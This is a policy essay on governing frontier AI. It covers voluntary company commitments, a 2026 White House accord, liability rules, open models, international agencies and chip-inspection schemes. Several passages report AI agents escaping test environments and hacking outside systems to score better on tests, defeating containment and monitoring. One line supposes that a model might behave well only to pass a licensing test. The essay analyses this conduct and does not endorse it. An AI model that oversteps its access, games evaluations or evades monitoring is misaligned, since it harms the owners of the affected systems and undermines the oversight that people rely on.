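Wang, Huang and colleagues made the most systematic check of the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight promises into a detailed scoring guide and searched for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories had kept them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

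A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights, not that they found the weights unprotected. Companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail, since that would help thieves. But they could let an outside auditor inspect it and publish a short verdict. Wang and colleagues similarly concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

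The average also includes firms such as Adobe and Palantir, which do not build frontier models, so it is a poor guide to how the leading laboratories behaved. OpenAI's high score is hard to attribute to the commitments because the company was already doing much of what it promised. The study also had no comparison group of similar companies that had not signed, so it measures how closely companies' visible conduct matched their promises, but not whether the promises changed that conduct.

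Safety frameworks have done worse in independent assessments. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

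These criteria are demanding for such a young field. However, Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could score 52% just by copying the best practices already in the twelve frameworks. Much of the shortfall was therefore not due to missing science.

Both studies mostly graded documents. The incidents of 2026 are a harsher test because they involved what the models did. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had also reached beyond their tests. All three companies deserve credit for disclosing the incidents, but their safety frameworks did not prevent them. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, *The New York Times* then reported that OpenAI executives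 had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The hope that tested practices would become law has partly come true. California and the European Union now require the largest developers to have safety frameworks, but neither the American president nor Congress has imposed such a requirement.

### The White House accord of 2026

After these incidents and calls from several company heads for slower progress, President Trump invited AI leaders to the White House on 29 September 2026. He and six of them signed a short "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*), so the name does not limit the accord to machines far more capable than people. He signed an order the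 same day adopting the term for the federal government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI. The sixth was Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips used to train frontier models. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). They agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

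- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in relation to hacking and to biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that the models do not break into other systems.
- **An internal checking team.** Employees confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Independent experts assess whether the controls work.
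- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

| Subject | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff and outside experts test models before release | The company monitors models during training and use |
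| Outside checks | Experts try to make the model misbehave | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Sharing information | Work towards sharing it with governments and other companies | Regular meetings between companies to set standards |
| Security | Protect unreleased weights from theft | Stop models from breaking into other systems; no specific promise about weights |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Reward people who report them | No promise |
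| AI-generated sound and images | Develop ways to mark them | No promise |
| Public reports | One for each significant new model | No promise; findings go to a board committee |
| Research on bias and privacy | Give it priority | No promise |
| Society's greatest challenges | Use AI to help with them | No specific promise |
| Oversight within the company | No promise | A checking team and a committee of independent directors |
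| Relation to law | Commitments last until similar rules are in force | Laws may eventually follow |

In 2026 the companies promised more supervision of themselves but less disclosure to outsiders. The board committee is the most useful addition. If OpenAI's executives did ignore their staff's warnings, a committee that heard directly from the people running the controls might have overruled the executives. But the signatories did not promise to publish what the auditors find, so customers and legislators may never learn of a bad result. The accord also lacks the central feature of a safety framework, a capability or test result that would oblige a company to stop. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many of the same companies had agreed in August to a separate voluntary framework with the government, and that officials annoyed smaller laboratories by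 keeping it private.

The outside audit could mean very little. Avani Desai argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not settle who is qualified to carry one out, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might help to design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree not to examine the greatest dangers. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but New York's experience with audits of hiring software suggests that the worry is justified. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler objects more broadly that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

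*Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) notes that even a company that skipped the audit would face no stated consequences. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks. Existing law offers one indirect means of enforcement, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. It might act against a developer that falsely claimed to have passed an audit, but a developer that openly withdrew from the accord would probably break no law. Duball observed that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would catch people misusing AI.

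Supporters see the accord as a beginning or as an achievement in itself. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, with some questions still open. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

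Congress has not agreed on a law to follow the voluntary commitments. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier House task force's ideas for legislation obsolete, and that consensus was "elusive". In 2023 the companies had promised to keep their commitments until similar rules were in force, and three years later the federal government was still relying on them.

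## Regulating uses, relying on liability and keeping models open

Many people in 2023 opposed special rules for frontier models, but for different reasons, so a good reply to one argument often does not answer the others. IBM wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Supporters of open models feared that rules would give a few companies control of the technology. Some researchers thought talk of extinction drew attention away from people AI was already harming. Others thought the danger was imaginary or the rules were too expensive.

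### Rules for uses

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified beside Altman and Marcus in May 2023. *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023) compares AI to a wrench, which a mechanic can use on a desk or an airplane. The law sets different rules for desks and airplanes, not for wrenches. Under IBM's plan, which it called "precision regulation", a chatbot that recommends restaurants would face few rules. A company that used AI to help decide who gets a loan, a home or a job would have to assess the effects, test for bias and keep testing. Montgomery also wanted some regulation of models themselves, with developers required to disclose how they had built a model and on what data.

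The main advantage of this approach is that officials already know what they are looking for. A banking regulator can recognise unfair lending without first deciding which models are dangerous. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), published a week after the pause letter, also favoured regulating uses. It noted that using a chatbot to summarise an article poses very different risks from using it for medical advice. Existing regulators would each apply five broad principles, such as safety and fairness, in their own fields. Ministers planned no new law at first, because they thought early legislation might burden businesses for little benefit.

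American officials added that much of the law was already in place. In April 2023 the heads of four federal agencies said that their powers over consumer protection, lending, employment and civil rights covered automated systems. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". She was right, because a lender who discriminates breaks the same law whether a clerk or a computer makes the decision.

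Rules for uses work best on users whom regulators can identify and whose licences they can revoke. Someone growing a virus to kill people is already committing a crime and will not comply with a requirement to file an impact assessment. The approach works even less well when an AI system does harm that no user wanted. Montgomery told the senators that a pause was unnecessary because "these systems are within our control today". As far as anyone knew, that was true of GPT-4. But when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026, no bank or hospital was using them, so rules for lending or medicine would not have applied. Laws against hacking did apply, but only once the agents had broken in.

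The British government moved away from a purely use-based approach. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), a response to comments on the earlier paper, ministers examined the case for new duties on developers of highly capable general-purpose models and accepted that legislation would eventually be necessary. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for those developers but did not introduce a bill in its first year.

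### Letting the courts decide

Liability is another way to avoid special rules. If courts make developers pay for the harm their models cause, officials don't need to work out in advance which models are dangerous. Developers, who know most about their models, decide how careful to be and pay if they misjudge it.

How well liability works depends partly on what a victim has to prove. Under negligence, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts ask, roughly, whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Negligence is hard to apply to frontier models because nobody has settled what reasonable care is. Strict liability avoids that question and gives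 a developer a reason to consider whether to build the model at all. But it may make a company pay for crimes by users it could not have stopped.

Neither rule deters a company from risking a catastrophe it could never pay for. Suppose Northgate, the invented developer from earlier sections, is worth $50 billion, and its new model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. For $200 million, Northgate could add safeguards that cut the chance to one in 10,000. The expected damage would fall from $1 billion to $100 million, so society would gain $900 million from safeguards that cost $200 million.

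The safeguards are a bad bargain for Northgate, which cannot lose more than the $50 billion it is worth. Under strict liability, its expected loss is $50 million without the safeguards and $5 million with them, so its shareholders would be spending $200 million to save $45 million. Under a negligence rule, a court would excuse Northgate if it had installed the safeguards, so they would save it the whole $50 million, which is still far less than they cost.

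Compulsory insurance could help. If Northgate had to carry $300 billion of cover, and the risk is treated as annual, a fair premium would be $300 million a year without the safeguards and $30 million with them, so the safeguards would pay for themselves. An insurer would also want to inspect the model, which would give Northgate an outside examiner with its own money at stake. But insurers normally set premiums from records of past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes. Few insurers would risk $300 billion on one client. A smaller policy would pay for lesser accidents, but the required cover would have to exceed about $222 billion to make these safeguards worth buying.

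Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts also use punitive damages, which a wrongdoer pays as punishment on top of compensating the victim. A developer whose small accident could easily have been a huge one would then pay for the larger risk it had taken. Suppose the unprotected model also has a 5% chance of an accident that does $10 million of damage, and the safeguards reduce this to 0.5%. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages, installing the safeguards cuts Northgate's expected punitive damages from $500 million to $50 million. Northgate can afford to pay $10 billion, so the threat is credible.

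| Rule | Expected cost without safeguards | Expected cost with safeguards | Saving | Worth $200 million to Northgate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if Northgate could pay for everything | $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, when it can lose only $50 billion | $50 million | $5 million | $45 million | No |
| Negligence, when it can lose only $50 billion | $50 million | Nothing | $50 million | No |
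| Compulsory insurance of $300 billion, counting only the premium | $300 million | $30 million | $270 million | Yes |
| Punitive damages of $10 billion after a small accident | $500 million | $50 million | $450 million | Yes |

Punitive damages of $10 billion would be a thousand times the harm done, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Weil's method also needs a small accident to happen before a catastrophe, and there might not be one.

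The same arithmetic shows that liability affects developers unequally. A company worth $1 trillion would buy the safeguards even without an insurance rule because it has enough to lose, but a start-up or an anonymous group that posts weights online would not. Liability also adds no deterrent against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

### Lawsuits in Congress

In their September 2023 framework, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed creating a regulator and letting people sue AI companies whose models breach privacy, violate civil rights or "otherwise cause cognizable harms", meaning harms that a court recognises. They did not specify whether the standard would be negligence or strict liability. They also asked Congress to ban some harms, including sexual deepfakes of real people. Congress did part of this in 2025, when it made publishing such images a crime.

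The senators also wanted to settle whether Section 230 protects AI companies. This part of a 1996 law shields websites from most lawsuits over what other people post on them. A chatbot composes its own answers, so it is doubtful that Section 230 covers them. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, describes a bill that would have denied the immunity in any civil claim or prosecution involving the use or provision of generative AI.

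The R Street Institute replied in *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* that Section 230 had made the modern internet possible by sparing companies a constant threat of lawsuits. That is a fair description of websites that host other people's words, but it is less convincing for a company whose own product wrote them. The critics had a better case that the bill was too broad, because the word "use" might have exposed a social network to lawsuits merely for running a user's post through an AI translator.

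IBM took a position between the two. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) told senators that AI should not get Section 230 protection, but that existing common law could handle most disputes. IBM opposed giving individuals a new right to sue companies for breaking the new rules, though victims could still bring existing kinds of lawsuit. It wanted expert agencies to enforce the rules and federal law to displace similar state laws.

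The Section 230 bill died without a vote in either chamber, but a later proposal went further. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft of nearly 300 pages that would repeal Section 230 altogether two years after becoming law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Developers would have a duty to reduce reasonably foreseeable harms, and individuals could sue both them and the companies that deploy their models, as Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* explains. Under this negligence standard, much would depend on what a developer should have foreseen. Lawyers could establish that more easily if developers also had to test their models and keep the results.

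The European Union has gone further towards strict liability for ordinary harms. It dropped a separate law on AI liability in 2025, but its revised product liability rules treat software as a product. Member states must put these rules into effect by 9 December 2026. Victims will then have to prove that the software was defective but not that its maker was careless. The rules exempt free, open-source software supplied outside a business.

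### Openness as a safeguard

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote the most radical reply to Anderljung and colleagues. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), he accepted for the sake of argument that AI might become the most powerful technology in history. He thought the rules they proposed would be a disaster if it did, and unnecessary but tolerable if it did not.

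Howard argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe, any more than a manufacturer can make a pen that will not write a blackmail note. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model locked up and let the public reach it through a narrow service such as ChatGPT. But people inside the company would still have the full model, which would give them a huge advantage over everybody else. Ambitious people would then try to get it too, by theft, bribery, spending $100 million on a model of their own, or taking jobs at the company or its regulator. Howard feared that the winners could become more powerful than any state.

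He preferred to give everyone access, arguing that most people are not malicious and could use the same models for defence. Governments would regulate high-risk uses, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. If a desktop DNA printer could make a dangerous virus, governments should secure the printers, which he thought far easier than policing the world's computers.

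This is a serious argument, partly because it does not depend on AI being harmless. But it assumes that defenders can keep up with attackers. In computer security they often can, because a programmer who finds a flaw can send everyone a fix within days. Biological attacks may be harder to defend against, because a new virus can spread around the world before anyone has made a vaccine. Even a thousand well-meaning biologists may not be able to offset the harm done by one attacker. Securing DNA printers would help in either case.

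Howard's fear of insiders also supports some of the rules he opposed. If a few employees control a very powerful model, the public has a strong interest in knowing that it exists, who can use it and whether an engineer can safely report abuse. Registration and whistleblower protection serve that interest, and neither requires a licence. His objection is much stronger against licensing, which Kapoor and Narayanan also opposed because they thought it would concentrate power.

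Howard wrote that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model only calculates numbers until somebody puts it to use. Since then, OpenAI's agents have hacked into other companies during a test, before any customer had used them. Howard could reply that giving an agent tools and a task is already a use. But rules on use would then have to cover what developers do inside their own laboratories, which he wanted to avoid.

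A broader group defended openness on the eve of the Bletchley summit. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* has 1,821 signatures, including those of company founders, civil-rights campaigners and a French minister. Its signatories accepted that criminals can abuse open models but said they can abuse closed ones too, and argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer. Like the statement on extinction, it attracted a wide range of people by leaving out details, and its signatories openly disagreed about how developers should release open models.

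A developer can let chosen researchers examine a model in private, so scrutiny does not strictly require publishing the weights. The signatories' best answer is that a company can refuse access to researchers it dislikes, whereas nobody can withdraw a published model, though this permanence is also the main danger of publishing one.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed the statement and made the economic case for open models in the Senate. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, said that open models could become a shared foundation for an industry, as open software had for the internet. He said that more people would find the models' faults, and that small firms could build products they could not afford to develop from scratch. He also argued that sharing would help America stay ahead of its adversaries. This argument is harder to follow, because an adversary can download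 an open model on the same day as everyone else.

A month later LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control, as Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported. Meta had a commercial interest in open models, because it earned its money from advertising and so lost few sales by giving models away, while free models hurt rivals who charged for theirs. LeCun had told the senators that not every model should be open, and by July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg was saying that Meta would have to be careful about which ones it released.

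### The harms already happening

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors objected to the pause letter for nearly the opposite reason to IBM's. They thought companies already had too much freedom. In a well-known 2021 paper, they had called language models "stochastic parrots" because the models string words together without understanding them. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they complained that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the flood of fake images and text, and the growing power of a few companies.

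More fundamentally, they argued that talk of powerful digital minds obscures companies' responsibility, because it makes harm sound like something machines will one day do when it comes from decisions companies make now. They wanted developers to disclose their training data and the design of their models, label synthetic media and take responsibility for what their products generate. These duties would apply to the developers of frontier models, so the group objected more to the reasons given for frontier regulation than to regulation itself.

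The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, shared this view. In *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, Myers West and Kak gave examples of people wrongly denied health coverage, or kept in custody because software predicted they would commit crimes. The institute's *2023 Landscape Confronting Tech Power* (2023) called for clear prohibitions and limits on the power of technology companies.

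Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether talk of extinction distracts people. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, or read nothing. The items about catastrophe made readers think AI more capable of causing one, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Every group thought the immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe. In one experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms slightly lower, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more people.

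This is good evidence about newspaper readers but weak evidence about legislators, who have limited time and may pass only one AI law in a decade. Still, one concern does not seem to have displaced the other in the main laws and orders of the period. Biden's executive order dealt with discrimination and workers' rights as well as frontier models, and the EU's AI Act covers both hiring software and systemic risk.

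A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 called for people to stop talking about AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This argument justifies paying attention to the risk of extinction, but it doesn't justify any particular law.

Events have supported the critics' warnings about fake images. In January 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, produce sexualised pictures of real women and children on a large scale. Events have given less support to the critics' dismissal of capable machines as a fantasy. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, both the critics and groups worried about extinction opposed it. The AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium’s defeat may signal a new political era* records that Amba Kak of the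 institute testified against the ban. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

### Doubts about the danger, and the price of rules

In his June 2023 essay *Why Ai Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error. He argued that living things fight to survive because they evolved to, whereas AI is mathematics that people write, own and control. He expected AI to give every child a tutor and every scientist an assistant, so he thought delaying it would cause deaths. In September, Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the Senate that uncontrollable general AI was "science fiction" (Crowell & Moring, 2023), although he also thought developers should not release models before they were safe.

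Andreessen is right that nobody has shown AI to have a survival instinct, but a system can do harm without one by pursuing a task in a way its makers did not intend. OpenAI's agents broke out because they were trying to score better on a test. The incident shows that writing and owning software does not guarantee control over it. The damage was limited, so the incident does not show that AI could kill everyone.

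LeCun based his reassurance on the limits of the technology, telling senators that language models had limited ability to reason and were far from human intelligence. But by July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and AI has since moved on to research mathematics. His other example, that a child can quickly learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, has held up better, since robots have been much slower to learn housework.

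Some fears from 2023 have not come true. The pause letter asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Anyone can now download a model at least as capable as GPT-4, and no known catastrophe has followed. Anderljung and colleagues predicted more cautiously that the next generation of models might have dangerous abilities. That prediction looks better, because Anthropic could not rule out such abilities in Claude Opus 4.

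Others accepted that AI might be dangerous but thought the rules premature. James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that the proposals lacked evidence of the problem and evidence that they would work. In *Rules for Robots*, he nonetheless wanted governments to evaluate existential risk carefully, and thought it might need more aggressive measures than other risks. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, suggested waiting a year or two, funding research on harms and creating an agency to investigate weak cybersecurity at power plants and similar sites. It also pointed out that a model capable enough to be dangerous might behave well just to pass a licensing test. Waiting did produce better evidence, but the advice to wait depends on the first serious harm being small enough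 to learn from.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the most thorough version of the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. New AI methods may arrive quickly, they argue, but hospitals, courts and companies will adopt them slowly, which gives society time to adjust. They doubt that training models to refuse harmful requests will prevent much misuse, because a fraudster's request can look the same as a marketer's. They expect more from defences that protect the recipient, such as email filters, and want governments to strengthen these instead of restricting who can have powerful models.

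Hospitals' slow adoption of AI offers little protection if the danger arises inside AI companies, which adopt their own products fastest. Anthropic, for example, used Claude to write most of its code. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that ordinary security methods, such as limiting what a system can reach and monitoring what it does, can keep even very capable AI under control. OpenAI's agents defeated such measures twice in one year. The company may just have applied them badly, but if these methods work only when every laboratory applies them well, that is a reason to check that laboratories do so.

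Steven Koonin, a physicist and former official in the US Department of Energy, accepts rules on how AI is used but thinks limits on its development will fail. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that the benefits of AI will make restraint politically impossible to sustain. Giving up nuclear weapons changed little in daily life for most countries, whereas holding back AI would mean slower drug discovery and worse cancer diagnosis, and doctors, farmers and programmers would object. This is a strong argument against a long pause but a much weaker one against a safety test that delays a product by a few weeks.

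Koonin nevertheless wants American developers to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body inspect them in confidence. He sees merit in letting such a body demand fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis, as bank examiners do. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These three sceptics would accept several of the baseline rules but oppose requiring government permission for new models.

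## International agreements and institutions

National rules apply only within a country, but a model's users and victims can be anywhere. Suppose Northgate's country has strict rules and its neighbour has none. A developer in the neighbouring country can offer an unsafe model over the internet to Northgate's customers, and a terrorist can use the model abroad to design a virus, then release the virus in Northgate's home town. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation might therefore fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it.

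Governments hesitate to restrain their own developers for fear of falling behind rival countries, much as AI companies hesitate to pause alone. No authority can impose a common rule on governments the way a government can on companies. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adds that rivals who would all prefer more testing may still skip it because none of them can check what the others are doing. An agreement therefore needs rules, a way to verify compliance, and a reason to join.

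### An atomic energy agency for AI

On 22 May 2023, six days after Sam Altman testified in the Senate, he and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not turning civilian material into weapons.

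The AI agency would oversee every project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed them. It would deal only with existential risk and leave each country to decide other issues, such as what an AI may say. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would need no licences or audits. The three also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI improves each year, an idea similar to one Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026.

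The comparison has some force. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, depending on how they are set up and how long they run, just as the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Shavit points out that after half a century of inspections, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while 33 have nuclear power. Alliances and the cost of a bomb are part of the reason so few have weapons, but the inspections show that an international body can monitor a technology with both good and terrible uses.

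The main weakness in comparing an AI agency to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is that an AI agency would have to start by restraining the leading countries, since they build the frontier models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, and IAEA inspectors do not check those arsenals. The five could easily support the IAEA because it mainly restrained other countries.

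Uranium is also scarce and heavy, whereas anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them onto a few disks. Inspectors may also learn enough from judging a model to help build one. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) mentions a widespread belief that some countries used the IAEA to pick up nuclear secrets. Finally, the IAEA can refer violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

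### Four smaller jobs

Ho and colleagues, who included academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, divided the work among four possible institutions rather than giving it all to one powerful agency. They acknowledged how each of the four might fail.

| Institution | What it would do | Existing model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about AI's risks and benefits | The UN's climate panel, the IPCC | Little research to assess, and pressure from governments |
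| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do | The UN's aviation agency | Standards take years to agree, and leading countries may stay out |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or build advanced models and give poorer countries access | Gavi, which supplies vaccines | Access could spread dangerous abilities |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading safety researchers computing power and access to models | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Companies may refuse access, and the project could drain their own safety teams |

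The commission would be the easiest to create because it would bind nobody. But the IPCC drew on 14,000 papers for its latest assessment, and a panel on frontier AI in 2023 would have had few to draw on. Ho and colleagues also doubted that a large, politically representative body could keep up with the technology.

Ho and colleagues suggest that the collaborative, besides its charitable purpose, could offer its models as a reward to countries that accept safety rules. But a model capable enough to persuade a government to give up its own plans would probably also be capable enough to misuse.

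Only the governance organization would try to make countries regulate, and Ho and colleagues left open how it would get countries to take part. They noted that a small group of friendly countries could agree faster but might find it harder to bring in others later.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

In August 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, roughly as international bodies already audit how countries oversee airlines, shipping and banks.

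First, governments agree on minimum standards. In Trager and colleagues' example, every country must license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The government of Northgate's home country passes such a law and sets up a regulator, and Northgate goes through much the same licensing process as in the earlier example. Data centres must turn away unlicensed developers.

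The international organization then audits the government. Its staff check that the law meets the standards and that the regulator enforces it. They do not need to enter Northgate's offices, so Northgate can keep its secrets more easily. A small country without enough experts could ask the organization to monitor its companies directly, but the country would keep the power to punish them.

Certification matters because certified countries would refuse to import AI products from uncertified ones, or other goods made with the help of uncertified AI, and would refuse to sell them advanced chips. If Northgate's government let its regulator weaken and the country lost its certification, Northgate would lose its foreign customers and its supply of chips, and would have good reason to complain to the government.

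Countries often fail to enforce treaties because sanctions are costly and each government hopes that another will impose them. Trager and colleagues therefore propose making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A government that kept trading with an offender would risk losing its own certificate, so governments would enforce the restrictions by default.

Aviation shows that countries can enforce international standards by restricting access to their markets. The UN's aviation agency audits each country's safety oversight but cannot ground planes. The American regulator may ban a country's airlines if that country falls short of the agency's standards, and China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if they meet the same standards. Trager and colleagues also cite research which found that treaties tied to trade are much more likely than others to achieve their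 intended effects.

Customs officers can block imported aircraft more easily than downloaded software, and Trager and colleagues admit that controls on software would need further development. Proving that nobody had used uncertified AI to design an imported car would be harder still. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a simpler variant, in which a country without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. This restriction would be easier to enforce because chips are physical objects from a few suppliers.

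A bigger problem is that market exclusion would be hard to use against the largest economies. Losing access to the American market would be ruinous for a small country, but if the United States or China stayed out, the other members would badly hurt themselves by excluding it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of one key market could start the agreement's collapse.

The proposals also leave out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. There were good reasons for this, since arms control is slow and private companies were doing most of the frontier work. But a government could avoid the rules by moving its most dangerous project into the defence ministry.

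### Inspecting chips

Any agreement that covers such projects needs a way to check compliance without relying on a rival's own regulator. Shavit, then at Harvard, designed one in March 2023 that makes use of frontier training's need for thousands of specialised chips running for weeks.

During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in memory. Under Shavit's plan, software built into the chip would briefly pause training at random moments, copy those weights to the owner's storage and record a short digital fingerprint of the copy. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, but it matches only that copy. The developer would also keep a full record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

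Inspectors would then pick chips at random. They would check each chip's serial number to make sure the owner had not secretly sold it, look for signs of physical tampering, and read the fingerprints. The developer would have to produce a training record that explained each fingerprint. To protect the developer's secrets, the two sides would test the record on computers that both trusted and that were disconnected from the outside world. They would repeat a few stretches of the training on those computers and check whether the results matched. They could also check whether the run had broken a rule, such as a limit on training compute or on a model's score in a hacking test.

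Inspectors need to examine only a small fraction of a company's chips to have a good chance of catching illegal training. A company might own 100,000 chips and keep 1,000 of them training a model for a month after it has passed the legal limit. If each chip records a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of the 1,000 will hold evidence by the end of the month. A chip picked at random from the 100,000 then has a 0.95% chance of holding evidence. If inspectors pick 240 chips at random, the chance that none holds evidence is 0.9905^240, or about 10%, so they would catch the company about nine times out of ten.

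Larger training runs are easier to detect because they use more chips. Shavit estimated that if there were ten million fast AI chips worldwide, detecting any forbidden run of 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Detecting runs the size of GPT-3's, about thirty times smaller, would take millions of inspections a year.

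Inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Shavit wanted governments to track each one from the factory, which looked feasible because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make them efficiently. But companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Some newer chips would also go untracked, because scientists use the same hardware for work such as climate modelling and no one had a reliable way to tell which chips were being used for AI.

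A determined government might also corrupt the chip's software with the manufacturer's help, or forge the training record. Forgery was the most fundamental unsolved problem. Researchers had proposed tests to check whether records were authentic, but others had found ways to fool those tests. Even a perfect system would miss a stolen model, because running a copy takes far less hardware than training the original.

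Progress on verification has since been uneven. Later in 2023 Shavit and two colleagues published tests that caught all the forgeries known at the time, but they could not prove that the tests would catch more sophisticated ones. Nvidia has built optional software that lets data-centre owners confirm where their chips are, which would help with tracking but does not record what the chips do. In July 2026 AI company employees called for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, which was partly a request for verification methods that governments still lacked.

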